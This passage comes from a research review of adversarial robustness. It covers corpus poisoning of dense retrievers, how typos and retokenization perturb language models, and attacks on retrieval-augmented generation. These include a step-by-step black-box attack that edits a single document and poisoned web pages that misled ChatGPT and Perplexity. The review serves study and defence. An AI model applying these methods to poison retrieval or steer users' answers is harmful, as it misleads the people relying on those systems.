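| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most striking gap, between Contriever and the other seven retrievers, is weak evidence of progress in retrievers. Contriever is the only one of the eight that scores by dot product, and Li and colleagues attribute its weakness largely to long vectors. BGE-M3, the other retriever of the older design, is a fairer comparison because it uses cosine similarity. Qwen3, ReasonIR and GTE, all built on large language models, were clearly harder to poison than BGE-M3, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed were not, at least on MS MARCO.

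Within a model family, larger retrievers seem harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 retriever to 11.0% for the largest. On NQ, however, the attack succeeded slightly less often against the middle-sized retriever than against the largest.

The attack's score of 0% against GTE deserves some suspicion, because it shows that one search for harmful passages failed, which is weaker than showing that none exist. Li and colleagues could not explain the result, since GTE's developers have not published the details of its training. Their attack also followed the approach of Zhong and colleagues, which is not the strongest available. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks on single subjects, GASLITE was at least 1.4 times as successful as that approach in every case. They also tried GASLITE on three newer retrievers, including the smallest Qwen3 model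 and Stella, which builds on a language model from the same family as GTE's. When the attacker knew the query, GASLITE reached the top ten every time on all three. When the attacker knew the subject, Stella was only slightly harder to attack than the average older retriever. The two studies set different goals, however, and reaching the top for a known query is far easier than doing so for new queries on any topic.

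### Does crowding cause the vulnerability?

Both studies found a link between crowding and poisoning success. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, among retrievers that score by cosine, those with crowded vectors, such as E5, were easier to attack than those with more evenly spread vectors, such as MiniLM. Li and colleagues measured crowding as the average cosine between randomly paired passages. On MS MARCO, it had a correlation of 0.91 with poisoning success across seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors.

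This evidence is weak. On MS MARCO, the seven retrievers fall into two groups, with success rates near zero in one and between about 5% and 10% in the other, so the correlation mostly reflects a single difference between the groups. For NQ and HotpotQA, the significant correlations that Li and colleagues discuss involve altered queries rather than poisoning. Retrievers also differ in training data, size and design, any of which could affect both crowding and vulnerability.

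To test the effect of crowding directly, Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 retriever further on MS MARCO, with a penalty for high cosines between passages. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine between passages fell from 0.801 to 0.139, and ranking quality stayed the same. But the retriever became no less sensitive to typos, synonyms or the other changes to queries, even though crowding had correlated strongly with sensitivity to typos and synonyms.

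The simplified model above offers a possible reason. In that model, the shared part adds the same amount to every honest passage's score, so it doesn't affect their order. A typo damages the distinctive part of the query, and removing the shared part doesn't repair it. An inserted passage, however, gains its advantage from the shared part. If the simplified model is roughly right, the penalty should have made the retriever harder to poison with all-purpose passages. Li and colleagues tested the retrained retriever only on altered queries, so their experiment doesn't show whether it did.

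### Why do the passages rarely transfer?

Li and colleagues also inserted the 50 passages made for each retriever into the collections searched by the others. The attack's success rate stayed below 1% for every pair of retrievers on all three collections, even when the target was Contriever.

A result in *TROPT*, the 2026 framework by Ben-Tov and Sharif, seems to contradict this. They attacked a proprietary OpenAI embedding model using only its public interface. They inserted ten passages with malicious content about Harry Potter into a collection of 8 million, and at least one reached the top ten for most new queries on the subject. This small proof of concept covered only one proprietary model and one subject.

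The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of attack. In a transfer test, the attacker writes a passage for one model and tries it on another. In the attack on OpenAI's model, the attacker optimized the passage directly against the target, whose interface returns the embedding of any text sent to it. An attacker can therefore average the embeddings of some sample queries, try random changes to a passage, and keep those that bring its embedding closer to that average. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted this search from an attack on language models. It doesn't need gradients, but it needs the embeddings, which an ordinary search box doesn't reveal.

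The lack of transfer counts against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they all learn the same fragile features from similar data. If that were true of retrievers, passages optimised for one should often fool another. Yet passages failed to transfer even between ReasonEmbed and the largest Qwen3 retriever, which are built on the same language model. Retrievers are alike in that each has a mean query direction and a search can find text that points towards it, but text that does so in one model generally doesn't in another.

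Superposition fits this pattern somewhat better, since in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred mainly between networks with similarly arranged features. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast with images when they made hubs using three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The hubs were the top result for about 76% of captions when one of the three encoders used the same image network as the fourth, and for under 0.2% otherwise. This doesn't confirm superposition, since almost any explanation would predict that attacks transfer between models that share a component.

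The tests on text may also understate how often attacks transfer. Most of the passages in Li and colleagues' study had limited success even on the retriever they were made for, so they were unlikely to succeed on others. The exceptions were the passages made for Contriever, but they relied on long vectors, which don't help against the other seven retrievers.

Counting only top results also hides partial transfer. When Zhang and colleagues' hubs failed on an unrelated encoder, their median rank was about 680 among about 5,000 images, compared with 2,500 for a random image. The hubs had moved closer to the captions in a model not used to make them, but not close enough to reach the top results. Li and colleagues recorded only whether a passage reached the top 20 among millions, so they would have missed an effect of this size.

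## How do small changes to a prompt mislead a language model?

A dense retriever reduces a passage to one vector and compares it with the query once, whereas a language model chooses its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. A small change to the prompt may therefore have no direct effect on most of these choices but still change one token, and with it the rest of the answer.

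### From a changed token to a changed answer

Language models pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, a layer computes three vectors: a query (unrelated to search queries), a key and a value. Position *i* scores each position *j* up to its own by

*sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d*

where *qᵢ* is the query at *i*, *kⱼ* is the key at *j*, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The layer exponentiates these scores and scales them to add up to 1. It then uses them as weights to average the value vectors, and position *i* receives the result.

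Replacing the token at *j* changes its key and value, so every later position receives slightly different information. In the next layer, those positions have altered queries, keys and values too. If both vectors in a score have shifted, their dot product becomes

*(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk*

Both shifts affect the score, and exponentiation then acts on the sum. Raising a score by 0.7 doubles its weight relative to the others.

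After the last layer, the model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether 221 is prime, which it isn't (13 × 17 = 221). If "No" has a score of 2.1, "Yes" has a score of 2.0, and all other tokens are negligible, their probabilities are about 52.5% and 47.5%. If a small change to the prompt lowers the score for "No" by 0.1 and raises the score for "Yes" by 0.1, the probabilities are reversed. A system that always picks the most probable token now begins with "Yes", and the most likely continuation is an argument that 221 is prime. If "No" had been ahead by 3 points, it would still have been the most probable token after the same change, so small changes do the most harm when the top scores are nearly equal.

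A small change to a prompt may damage only a small part of the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that an altered response can look much like the original but differ in a number, a medical condition or the conclusion. They use shifts in attention to diagnose such failures but don't consider these shifts a complete explanation, since the value vectors and the rest of the network also affect the output.

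Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured these effects inside small models. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and compared the continuations that a model wrote for the original and altered versions. They calculated the difference as the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. With GPT-2, replacing 5% of tokens at random gave a difference of 0.18, replacing 5% of words with synonyms gave 0.13, and replacing 5% of characters with ones from neighbouring keys gave 0.51.

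Typos look far worse in this comparison partly because their rate is measured per character rather than per token. If 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain a typo. Replacing 30% of tokens at random gave a difference of 0.58, so a misspelt word seems to disrupt GPT-2 about as much as a random one.

Chan and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of GPT-2 carried the disturbance. They ran the model on an altered passage, replaced the output of one attention head with its output for the original passage, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. GPT-2 has 144 of these heads, with several working in parallel in each layer. Restoring a head's original output tended to help more if the head's weights favoured copying the tokens it attended to. For random substitutions, the rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.76, or 0.73 after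 controlling for the head's layer and the overall size of its weights. These heads may pass altered tokens on to the output, but the correlation doesn't prove that copying causes the damage.

### Different tokens for the same text

Any change to a text might also change its meaning. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, avoided this problem by changing the tokens without changing any characters. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a text. For example, "probable" can be a single token or the two tokens "prob" and "able". The tokeniser, the program that splits the text, always splits a given text the same way, so the alternatives rarely appear in training.

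Even so, the model learned to recognise unusually split text. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, a passage split into tokens in an unusual way, followed by the same passage split normally. In the second copy, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 94%, compared with about 8% when the first copy was left out.

They also tracked how OLMo's internal state at the end of a prompt changed during training. The shift caused by unusual splitting shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The last layer differs from the one before only by a step that rescales the vector, so the growth there may reflect the rescaling more than any new processing.

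The remaining differences still affected the model's answers. Jain and colleagues had OLMo write short programs from prompts split into tokens in many different ways. OLMo always picked the most probable next token, so any variation in its answers to the same prompt came from the splitting. On average, it failed more often with these splits than when it was given the standard split and sampled its answers at random. It also solved some problems only when the prompt was split in an unusual way.

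In the same test, typos did less harm than unusual splitting. This is surprising because only the typos are visible to a reader. But the two changes may not have been equally extensive, because the typos affected only the written description of each program and the paper mentions no such limit for the splitting.

These results are the clearest evidence that a language model's answer can depend on something irrelevant to the task, because the altered input keeps exactly the same meaning, which a synonym swap cannot guarantee. The method is less useful as an attack, since someone who can submit only text cannot control how it is tokenised.

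### How much does ordinary noise matter?

Questions from real users contain typos, odd spacing and unusual phrasing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised in October) tested how such variations affect scores on eight well-known benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two are HumanEval, which asks for short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

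They altered the questions in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing function words;
- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
- added text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal;
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

The table covers seven of the eight models in the main tests. Each drop is the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of that kind, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

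| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
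| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The most harmful word-level changes lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.49 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.32 points. Both changes altered the text heavily. GPT-5 lost the most when each word had a 50% chance of a typo. Claude lost the most when Romanou and colleagues inserted up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, often in the middle of a word. The difference between the two models may not mean much, because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

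Paraphrases, which read naturally, did almost no harm to any of these models except GPT-5. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that most of BERT's apparent weakness disappeared once the edits had to preserve meaning and read well. But Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have made some questions easier by putting them into standard language.

GPT-5, using more reasoning than in the main test, compared 2,400 of the altered questions with the originals to check that the answers were still the same. The sample covered the four changes most likely to affect meaning, and GPT-5 found only five failures. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

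This check shows that the altered questions kept the necessary information, but not that a person could easily use it. The judges saw the original beside the altered version, which makes garbled words much easier to read. The check did not test how well people answer the altered questions without seeing the originals.

Some of the lost points may also reflect badly formatted replies rather than wrong choices. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at each end reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. That is well below random guessing, probably because many of its replies contained no answer in the required format.

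In the programming test, the models often copied the damaged text into their answers. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, because it reproduced broken words such as "numbe r" in its code, which made programs fail even when their logic was right.

### Hard questions and fragile answers

A low score can mean that a model lacks knowledge, or that it knows the answer but is easily thrown off by the wording. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues recorded each answer as *Y* = 1 if correct and *Y* = 0 if wrong, for every question *D* and every version *P* of it. They then split the variance of these results into two parts:

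*Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for each question) + average of (variance of Y within each question)*

The first part is large if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if its answer to the same question changes with the wording.

For example, suppose a model gets one question right in every version, another wrong in every version, and a third right in half of them. Its overall accuracy is 50%, and the total variance is 0.25. Differences between questions account for two-thirds of this variance, and changes in the wording of the third question account for the rest.

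Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. A high share of the variance doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can have a high share if it answers the few remaining questions correctly only some of the time. The share also depends on which changes researchers test, since harsher ones would raise it.

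These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and one run doesn't show whether a different answer came from this randomness or from the wording. The problem is smaller for the average drops in accuracy, because random gains and losses tend to cancel out.

A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of the new rankings probably just swapped models with similar scores. The rankings before and after the typos had an average correlation of 0.82. A correlation of 1 means no change, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six gives 0.94. This comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5.

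### Random changes and chosen ones

Even the worst drops in *Brittlebench* are averages over random errors. Romanou and colleagues picked the most harmful of several types of change, but they didn't search for the specific typo that would make a model fail on a given question. An attacker can search for that typo, and needs to find only one that works.

Repeated attempts can make a reliable model look fragile. According to *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024), one earlier attack on maths problems counted as successful if the model got any one of 100 altered versions wrong. Against a model that answers 99% of versions correctly and errs at random on the rest, such an attack would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

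Chan and colleagues made a better comparison by putting chosen and random tokens in the same positions. They picked the chosen tokens from a gradient-based shortlist of 50 candidates per position to raise the text's average surprise, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. With 5% of tokens selected, the chosen replacements changed GPT-2's continuation by 0.25 on average and the random ones by 0.18. With 30%, the figures were 0.64 and 0.57. The chosen replacements changed the continuation more than the random ones in all six models at both rates.

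The attack's advantage over random changes was proportionally larger when fewer tokens changed, as it was with typos in BERT. At higher rates, random changes already do so much damage that choosing them carefully adds less. The gradient alone was a poor guide to which token to use. When the attack took only the token that the gradient ranked first, surprise rose to 8.9, compared with about 8.5 for random tokens. When it chose from a shortlist of 100, surprise reached 11.7.

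This experiment shows that deliberately chosen changes affect language models more than random changes do, as Szegedy and colleagues found with image classifiers. It doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the replacements could change the meaning. A person would also continue a passage differently if someone had replaced one word in twenty.

Older experiments came closer to meeting that condition. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added phrases with no content to questions for a model that answered by selecting operations such as "next" or "min". Four phrases containing words linked to the wrong operations reduced the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Similar phrases without such words reduced it only to 27.1%, so most of the drop came from the choice of words rather than the extra length.

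The following year, Wallace and colleagues tested their universal triggers on film reviews, excluding trigger words that express an opinion. Adding one unrelated word to the start of positive reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words reduced it to 29.1%, and ten to 13%. A person would still recognise the reviews as positive, so the classifier was wrong.

They also attacked models that find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Adding a short text that contained a false answer led one model to give that answer to 72% of questions beginning with "why". The false answer alone worked much less often, because these models had learned to look for words that usually appear next to an answer.

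The triggers often transferred to other models. The one for "why" questions worked 32% of the time on the model that Wallace and colleagues had optimised it for, and 50% of the time on a model with a different kind of embedding. But the one for "who" questions fell from 48% to 4%. A trigger made for the smallest GPT-2 also worked on a version with about three times as many weights.

The original triggers were mostly strings of unrelated words, which a filter or reader could notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that an attacker could generate triggers that read naturally and still mislead a classifier. Optimised text can also make a language model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

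### Irrelevant facts in maths problems

An attacker doesn't always need to optimise the extra text. *Cutting Through the Noise* added irrelevant variables to maths problems, and language models used those variables in their calculations. For example, a problem about how many apples Sara has left might also mention how many her brother picked.

*DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to maths problems in Bengali. With five worked examples in the prompt, these details reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, from 53.7% to 13.0%. Details about people or things related to the subject of the problem did the most harm, producing error rates between 46% and 94% across different types of model.

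Maths problems make good tests because each has one correct answer, which an irrelevant fact doesn't change. However, the edit is usually visible, and people can be distracted too. As with adversarial examples on images, the models rely on a pattern that usually works, since most numbers in a school maths problem are needed to solve it. Someone writing a prompt can exploit this without knowing the network's weights.

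### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues argue that scale will not solve the problem, because Claude and GPT-5 lost about as many points from word-level changes as much smaller models did. But the models started from very different scores, so points lost are an incomplete comparison. Under the worst word-level change, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 22% of its correct answers and Claude lost about 8%.

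Within a model family, larger models lost modestly less to typos. The loss fell from 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B to 7.5 for Qwen3 32B, and from 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B to 7.1 for the 70B. Size didn't consistently help with padding, as Qwen3 8B lost more than either the 4B or the 32B model. Claude and GPT-5 lost less than two points from padding, but their developers don't publish their sizes, and training may matter more than size here.

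The smaller models that Chan and colleagues studied showed no clear benefit from size. Randomly replacing 5% of tokens changed the continuation by 0.18 in every GPT-2 model, from the smallest to one about twelve times as large. For chosen replacements, the change fell only slightly with size, from 0.25 to 0.24.

Training after the initial stage seems to make language models more robust, at least to unusual token splits. Jain and colleagues found that after OLMo trained on examples of instructions and good responses, it became much better at programming with both standard and unusual splits. It still failed more often with the unusual ones.

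Longer reasoning could help a model work out what a garbled question means before answering. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude with three word-level changes. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points (from 92.0% to 89.2%) without written reasoning and by 2.38 points (from 93.0% to 90.6%) with it, so the loss was about a seventh smaller.

These losses are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost from the same three changes in the main test. One reason may be that this analysis left out questions for which the researchers couldn't extract an answer from the reply. That would fit the suspicion that formatting caused some of the losses in the main test.

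Noise can also impair a model's reasoning. GPT-5 rated the quality of Claude's reasoning two to three points lower, out of 100, when the question contained errors. Tests that score only the final answer may not detect this damage. In examples from *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), models given altered prompts reached the right answer through false steps, such as "20/3=5".

Reasoning seems to help more with irrelevant facts than with typos. In *DAGGER*, models trained to reason at length lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, while models that followed worked examples lost as many as 40.7. Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, was the most accurate, at 71.4%. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens but were also trained differently, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap. They plausibly help, though, because a model that writes out its steps can notice that a number plays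 no part in the solution.

The newest models these studies tested are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main test, so its loss of 9.32 points doesn't show how well it would perform if it reasoned for longer.

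## Why does retrieval-augmented generation combine both weaknesses?

In a RAG system, the user writes only part of the prompt, and most of the rest is passages chosen by the retriever. A passage that misleads the retriever therefore goes straight to the language model. In the formula for the whole process, *y = F(q, R(q, D), P)*, the collection *D* is an input to the retriever *R*, whose output is an input to the language model *F*. Anyone who can add to the collection can therefore put text in the prompt without access to the user, the instruction or either network. Tran and colleagues regard the collection as a particularly exposed part of RAG because many kinds of attack need only an inserted document.

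*The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes a test of this route on commercial systems. The researchers invented people, posted documents about them on public sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and checked that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered questions about them correctly. They then posted poisoned documents about the same people. Both systems retrieved these for nearly every answer, and accuracy fell by 95% in ChatGPT and 65% in Perplexity. Both stages were easy to attack in this test because few other documents could compete to be retrieved and the models had learned nothing about these people in training. An attack on a well-documented subject would probably succeed less often.

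The question *q* appears twice in the formula, because the retriever and the language model both read it. A typo in a question can therefore cause an error at either stage.

### Attacks multiply, accidents add up

According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adversarial attacks on RAG exploit a lack of robustness in both the retriever and the language model. Whether the combined system is weaker than either component alone depends on what counts as a failure.

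An attacker who wants a particular false answer has to pass both stages. The retriever must return the planted passage, and the language model must then follow it:

*P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes as intended, given retrieved)*

If each factor is 50%, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. The second factor is measured only over cases where the retriever returned the passage, so the formula holds even if the two stages are not independent. The product cannot exceed either factor.

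An accident needs only one stage to go wrong. If a typo makes the retriever miss the right passage, the answer may be wrong however well the language model reads. If the retriever finds the right passage, the model may still misread the question. Let *a* be the share of answers spoiled by retrieval and *b* the share spoiled by the model. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the total is

*1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab*

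If retrieval and generation each had a 10% chance of failing by accident, 19% of answers would be wrong, because a failure at either stage is enough. RAG therefore adds together the weaknesses of its parts when the threat is noise. A targeted attack has to succeed at both stages, so with a 10% chance at each it would work only 1% of the time. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer needs only one stage to fail.

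The 19% figure assumes that the two stages fail independently, which is doubtful when the same typo affects both. The combined failure rate would be 10% if they failed on exactly the same questions and 20% if they never failed on the same question.

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured the stages separately. They misspelt 10% or 25% of the words in questions from three collections, making five versions of each question. They then tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, once with no passages and once with only the correct passages. Typos greatly reduced accuracy when the models had no passages, but the models mostly recovered when given the correct ones, especially when only 10% of the words contained typos.

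For mild typos, then, *b* is small, and most of the loss should come from retrieval. But the stages still interact, because when a typo makes the retriever miss the right passage, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and typos harm it most when it does so.

Perçin and colleagues also tested BM25, a keyword-search method, and found that typos hurt it less than they hurt the dense retrievers, but needless extra wording hurt it more. Replacing a neural retriever with keyword search would therefore reduce the loss from typos but increase the loss from extra wording.

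A newer model still had the problem. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tests adaptive RAG, in which the system decides when to search. With QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, spelling errors in the questions reduced accuracy on one collection from 63.4% to 50.6%. This loss occurred with BM25, which is not a neural retriever. Accuracy also fell substantially with Contriever, a neural retriever. These figures cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much each stage contributed.

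### One altered document among 8.8 million

The attack in *The Silent Saboteur* aims one small edit at both stages. This black-box attack works in four steps:

1. Imitate the retriever. The attacker asks the RAG system to list the passages it used, and trains a surrogate on the results for several thousand questions. A second round of training teaches the surrogate to tell the top three passages from near misses, and about 20 examples are enough for this.
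2. Find the influential words. The attacker deletes each word of the target passage in turn and records how much the surrogate's relevance score changes. Positions where earlier replacements worked well get priority.
3. Replace a word. The candidates come from the question itself and from BERT's vocabulary. A small network learns by trial and error which one to choose.
4. Score the result. The score rises if the surrogate finds the passage more relevant, and if the language model's answer draws on the passage more. It falls sharply if the passage is less than 97% similar to the original.

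Song and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions and 100 questions about controversial topics, such as whether Halloween should always fall on a Saturday. On the controversial questions, the attack counted as a success if it changed the stance of the answer. The retriever was Co-Condenser, which builds on BERT, and the language models all date from 2024.

| Questions | Language model | Retrieval success | Generation success, given retrieval | Overall success | Words changed |
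|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | LLaMA-3-8B | 65% | 69.2% | 45% | 4.2% |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 66.6% | 44% | 4.6% |
| Factual | GPT-4o | 64% | 62.5% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Stance | LLaMA-3-8B | 79% | 59.4% | 47% | 3.1% |
| Stance | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 54.6% | 41% | 3.1% |
| Stance | GPT-4o | 74% | 58.1% | 43% | 3.1% |

Each overall rate is the product of the rates for the two stages. In the first row, the edited passage entered the top three for 65 of the 100 questions (65%), and the answer changed as intended for 45 of those 65 (69.2%), so the overall rate is 45%.

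The edits helped more with retrieval for stance questions than for factual ones, but the answers to stance questions were harder to change. Song and colleagues suggest that controversial topics give the attacker more passages to work with and the language model more opposing views to weigh. However, the collection for factual questions holds 8.8 million passages, while the stance collection holds only about 2,000 documents. For stance questions, the researchers also tried suitable documents one after another until one entered the top three, so a success may have taken several attempts.

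The attack also worked on more elaborate systems. With 50 random questions, it succeeded more than 40% of the time both when Co-Condenser reranked BM25's results and when the system combined the two methods' results.

### Whose weakness does the attack exploit?

Song and colleagues conclude that both the retriever and the language model are sensitive to small changes in wording. Their control experiments support this much better for the retriever than for the language model.

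In the simplest control, the researchers inserted a plain statement of the false answer, without optimisation, and changed 40% of the factual answers, compared with 45% for the full attack. The plain statement entered the top three more often (84% compared with 65%), but the model followed it less often (47.6% compared with 69.2%). The full attack's passages averaged 110 words and gave supporting detail for the false answer, which may be more convincing than a bare statement. The full attack also started at a disadvantage, because the researchers had discarded every factual draft that already ranked in the top three.

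Another control removed the part of the score that rewards influence on the language model, so the search chose words only for their effect on the retriever. Retrieval success stayed at 65%, while overall success fell from 45% to 40%, and from 47% to 44% on stance questions. The edits were therefore almost as effective when the attacker ignored the language model.

A difference of five questions in 100 could also be due to chance. Suppose the two versions of the attack had different results on exactly five questions, and only the full version succeeded on those five. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. If their results differed on more questions, with only the other version succeeding on some of them, the evidence would be weaker.

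When Song and colleagues included the reward for influence, the answers drew more on the planted passage for 13% of factual questions and 24% of stance questions, as judged by a language model. A passage's wording therefore seems to somewhat affect how much the answering model uses it, even if the wording seldom decides the answer.

The experiment has no control in which the unedited false passage is put straight into the prompt. If the model repeated the falsehood about 69% of the time in that case too, the edits would have contributed nothing at the second stage. The closest available figure is 61.5%, the generation success rate of edits made only for the retriever. Most of the second stage's success therefore seems to come from what the passage claims rather than from the edits.

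The retriever's errors are better documented, since every factual passage started outside the top three and nearly two-thirds entered it after a few replacements. The attack depends heavily on finding the right words for the retriever. Without the second round of surrogate training, retrieval success fell to 30%, while generation success stayed at 70%.

But many of those words come from the question. In the liver passage, the attack inserted "that" and "produces", which both appear in the question. In a passage about Halloween, it replaced "pedestrians" with "Halloween" and "weekend" with "Saturday". Part of the effect may therefore be ordinary keyword matching, which would also work on BM25.

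The Halloween passage also shows how poorly the similarity check preserves meaning. The original says that about 43% more pedestrians die on Halloween than on other autumn nights. The edited version refers to "43% more Halloween dying on the holiday". Yet the successful passages averaged more than 99% similarity to their originals, as measured by the surrogate retriever.

Even if a score of 99% were trustworthy, the passage's rank could still change a lot. If the score is a cosine between vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.994 means the two vectors are √(2 − 2 × 0.994), or about 0.11, apart. The passage's similarity to a question could then rise by up to 0.11, which may be enough to overtake many other passages in a collection of millions.

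### Typos in documents and additions to questions

In an earlier study, *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024), Cho and colleagues instead put typos chosen to look accidental into the documents. Tran and colleagues cite the study as evidence that meaningless errors can disrupt retrieval.

The effect of such typos depends on whether the attacker can replace the clean document or only add a misspelt version. If the attacker replaces it, the answer is spoiled when either the retriever misses the document or the language model misreads the damaged part, so this case follows the sum for accidents. If the attacker can only add a version, the result is closer to the product for attacks, because the clean document can still supply the right answer unless the misspelt one pushes it out of the results or the model relies on the misspelt one instead.

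The language models that Perçin and colleagues tested mostly recovered from mild typos when given the right passages, but those typos were random and appeared in the questions. A model that reads a damaged document may have no other source for a misspelt name or number, so the results don't show whether Cho and colleagues' attack would still work.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, added a few tokens to the start of the user's question without changing the documents. They searched for tokens that would make the retriever return a chosen wrong passage and drop the right one from the top ten. The search moves the question's vector towards the wrong passage and away from the right one, and it needs access to the network that computes the vectors.

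The attack masked each token of the wrong passage in turn and measured how far the passage's vector moved. The tokens whose masking moved it most became the first draft of the prefix, which a gradient-based search then improved. With a five-token prefix, the wrong passage reached the top ten for 30% to 89% of questions, depending on the network and the collection.

These numbers come from easy conditions. Each collection held only 1,000 entries. Three of the four networks were general language models that Hu and colleagues used as retrievers by averaging their internal vectors, and they were not very good at it. GPT-J, the most vulnerable on every collection, found the right film-industry entry among its first ten results for only 51.5% of unaltered questions. (The tests of the attack left out the questions on which retrieval had already failed.)

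SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a network trained for retrieval, found the right entry for at least 96.9% of questions in every collection. With ten tokens, the attack reached this network's top ten for 20% to 29% of questions in three collections and for 72% in the fourth.

The starting words seem to matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues adapted two general search methods to the same task, including the one that Wallace and colleagues used for their triggers. With the network Mistral-7B, neither method got the wrong passage into the top ten for more than 7.3% of questions, while the full method did so for 30% to 59%. The methods also differ in other ways, but a prefix built from a passage's most distinctive words ought to bring up that passage. A person who saw those words in front of a question might also be unsure what the user wanted.

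Hu and colleagues give examples in which the wrong passage led to a wrong answer, but the success rates in their main results measure only how often the wrong passage was retrieved.

The attack also requires control over what the user types. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) argues that changing the prompt is impractical for an attacker without access to users' queries. An attacker could get around this by supplying text that people add to their own questions. Tran and colleagues describe such an attack from 2025, which hides a natural-sounding trigger phrase in an instruction prompt and pairs it with planted documents.

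A later attack, *EmoRAG* (2025), likewise uses minor changes to symbols to take over retrieval. It outperformed the poisoning and prompt attacks that its developers adapted for comparison. Its success suggests that retrieval remained sensitive to small, meaningless additions, but it doesn't repeat Hu and colleagues' experiment on stronger models.

### When the two goals conflict

*EmoRAG* also reports that conventional poisoned passages are easily retrieved but often fail to produce the intended answer. The retriever favours text that resembles the question, but the attack also needs text that the language model will follow. Words chosen to attract the retriever can make a passage garbled and less convincing, while persuasive text or instructions that have little to do with the question can make it harder to retrieve.

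Song and colleagues encountered this conflict in rare cases, when rewarding a passage for influencing the language model kept it out of the top three. They switched the reward off for those passages.

Attackers have found two ways to reduce the conflict. The first is to use a separate part of the passage for each goal. In PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack described by Tran and colleagues, one segment is designed to get the passage retrieved and another contains the false claim. The second is to search for text that serves both goals. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (2025) scores each candidate passage on its similarity to the question and on how likely a language model is to answer wrongly after reading it.

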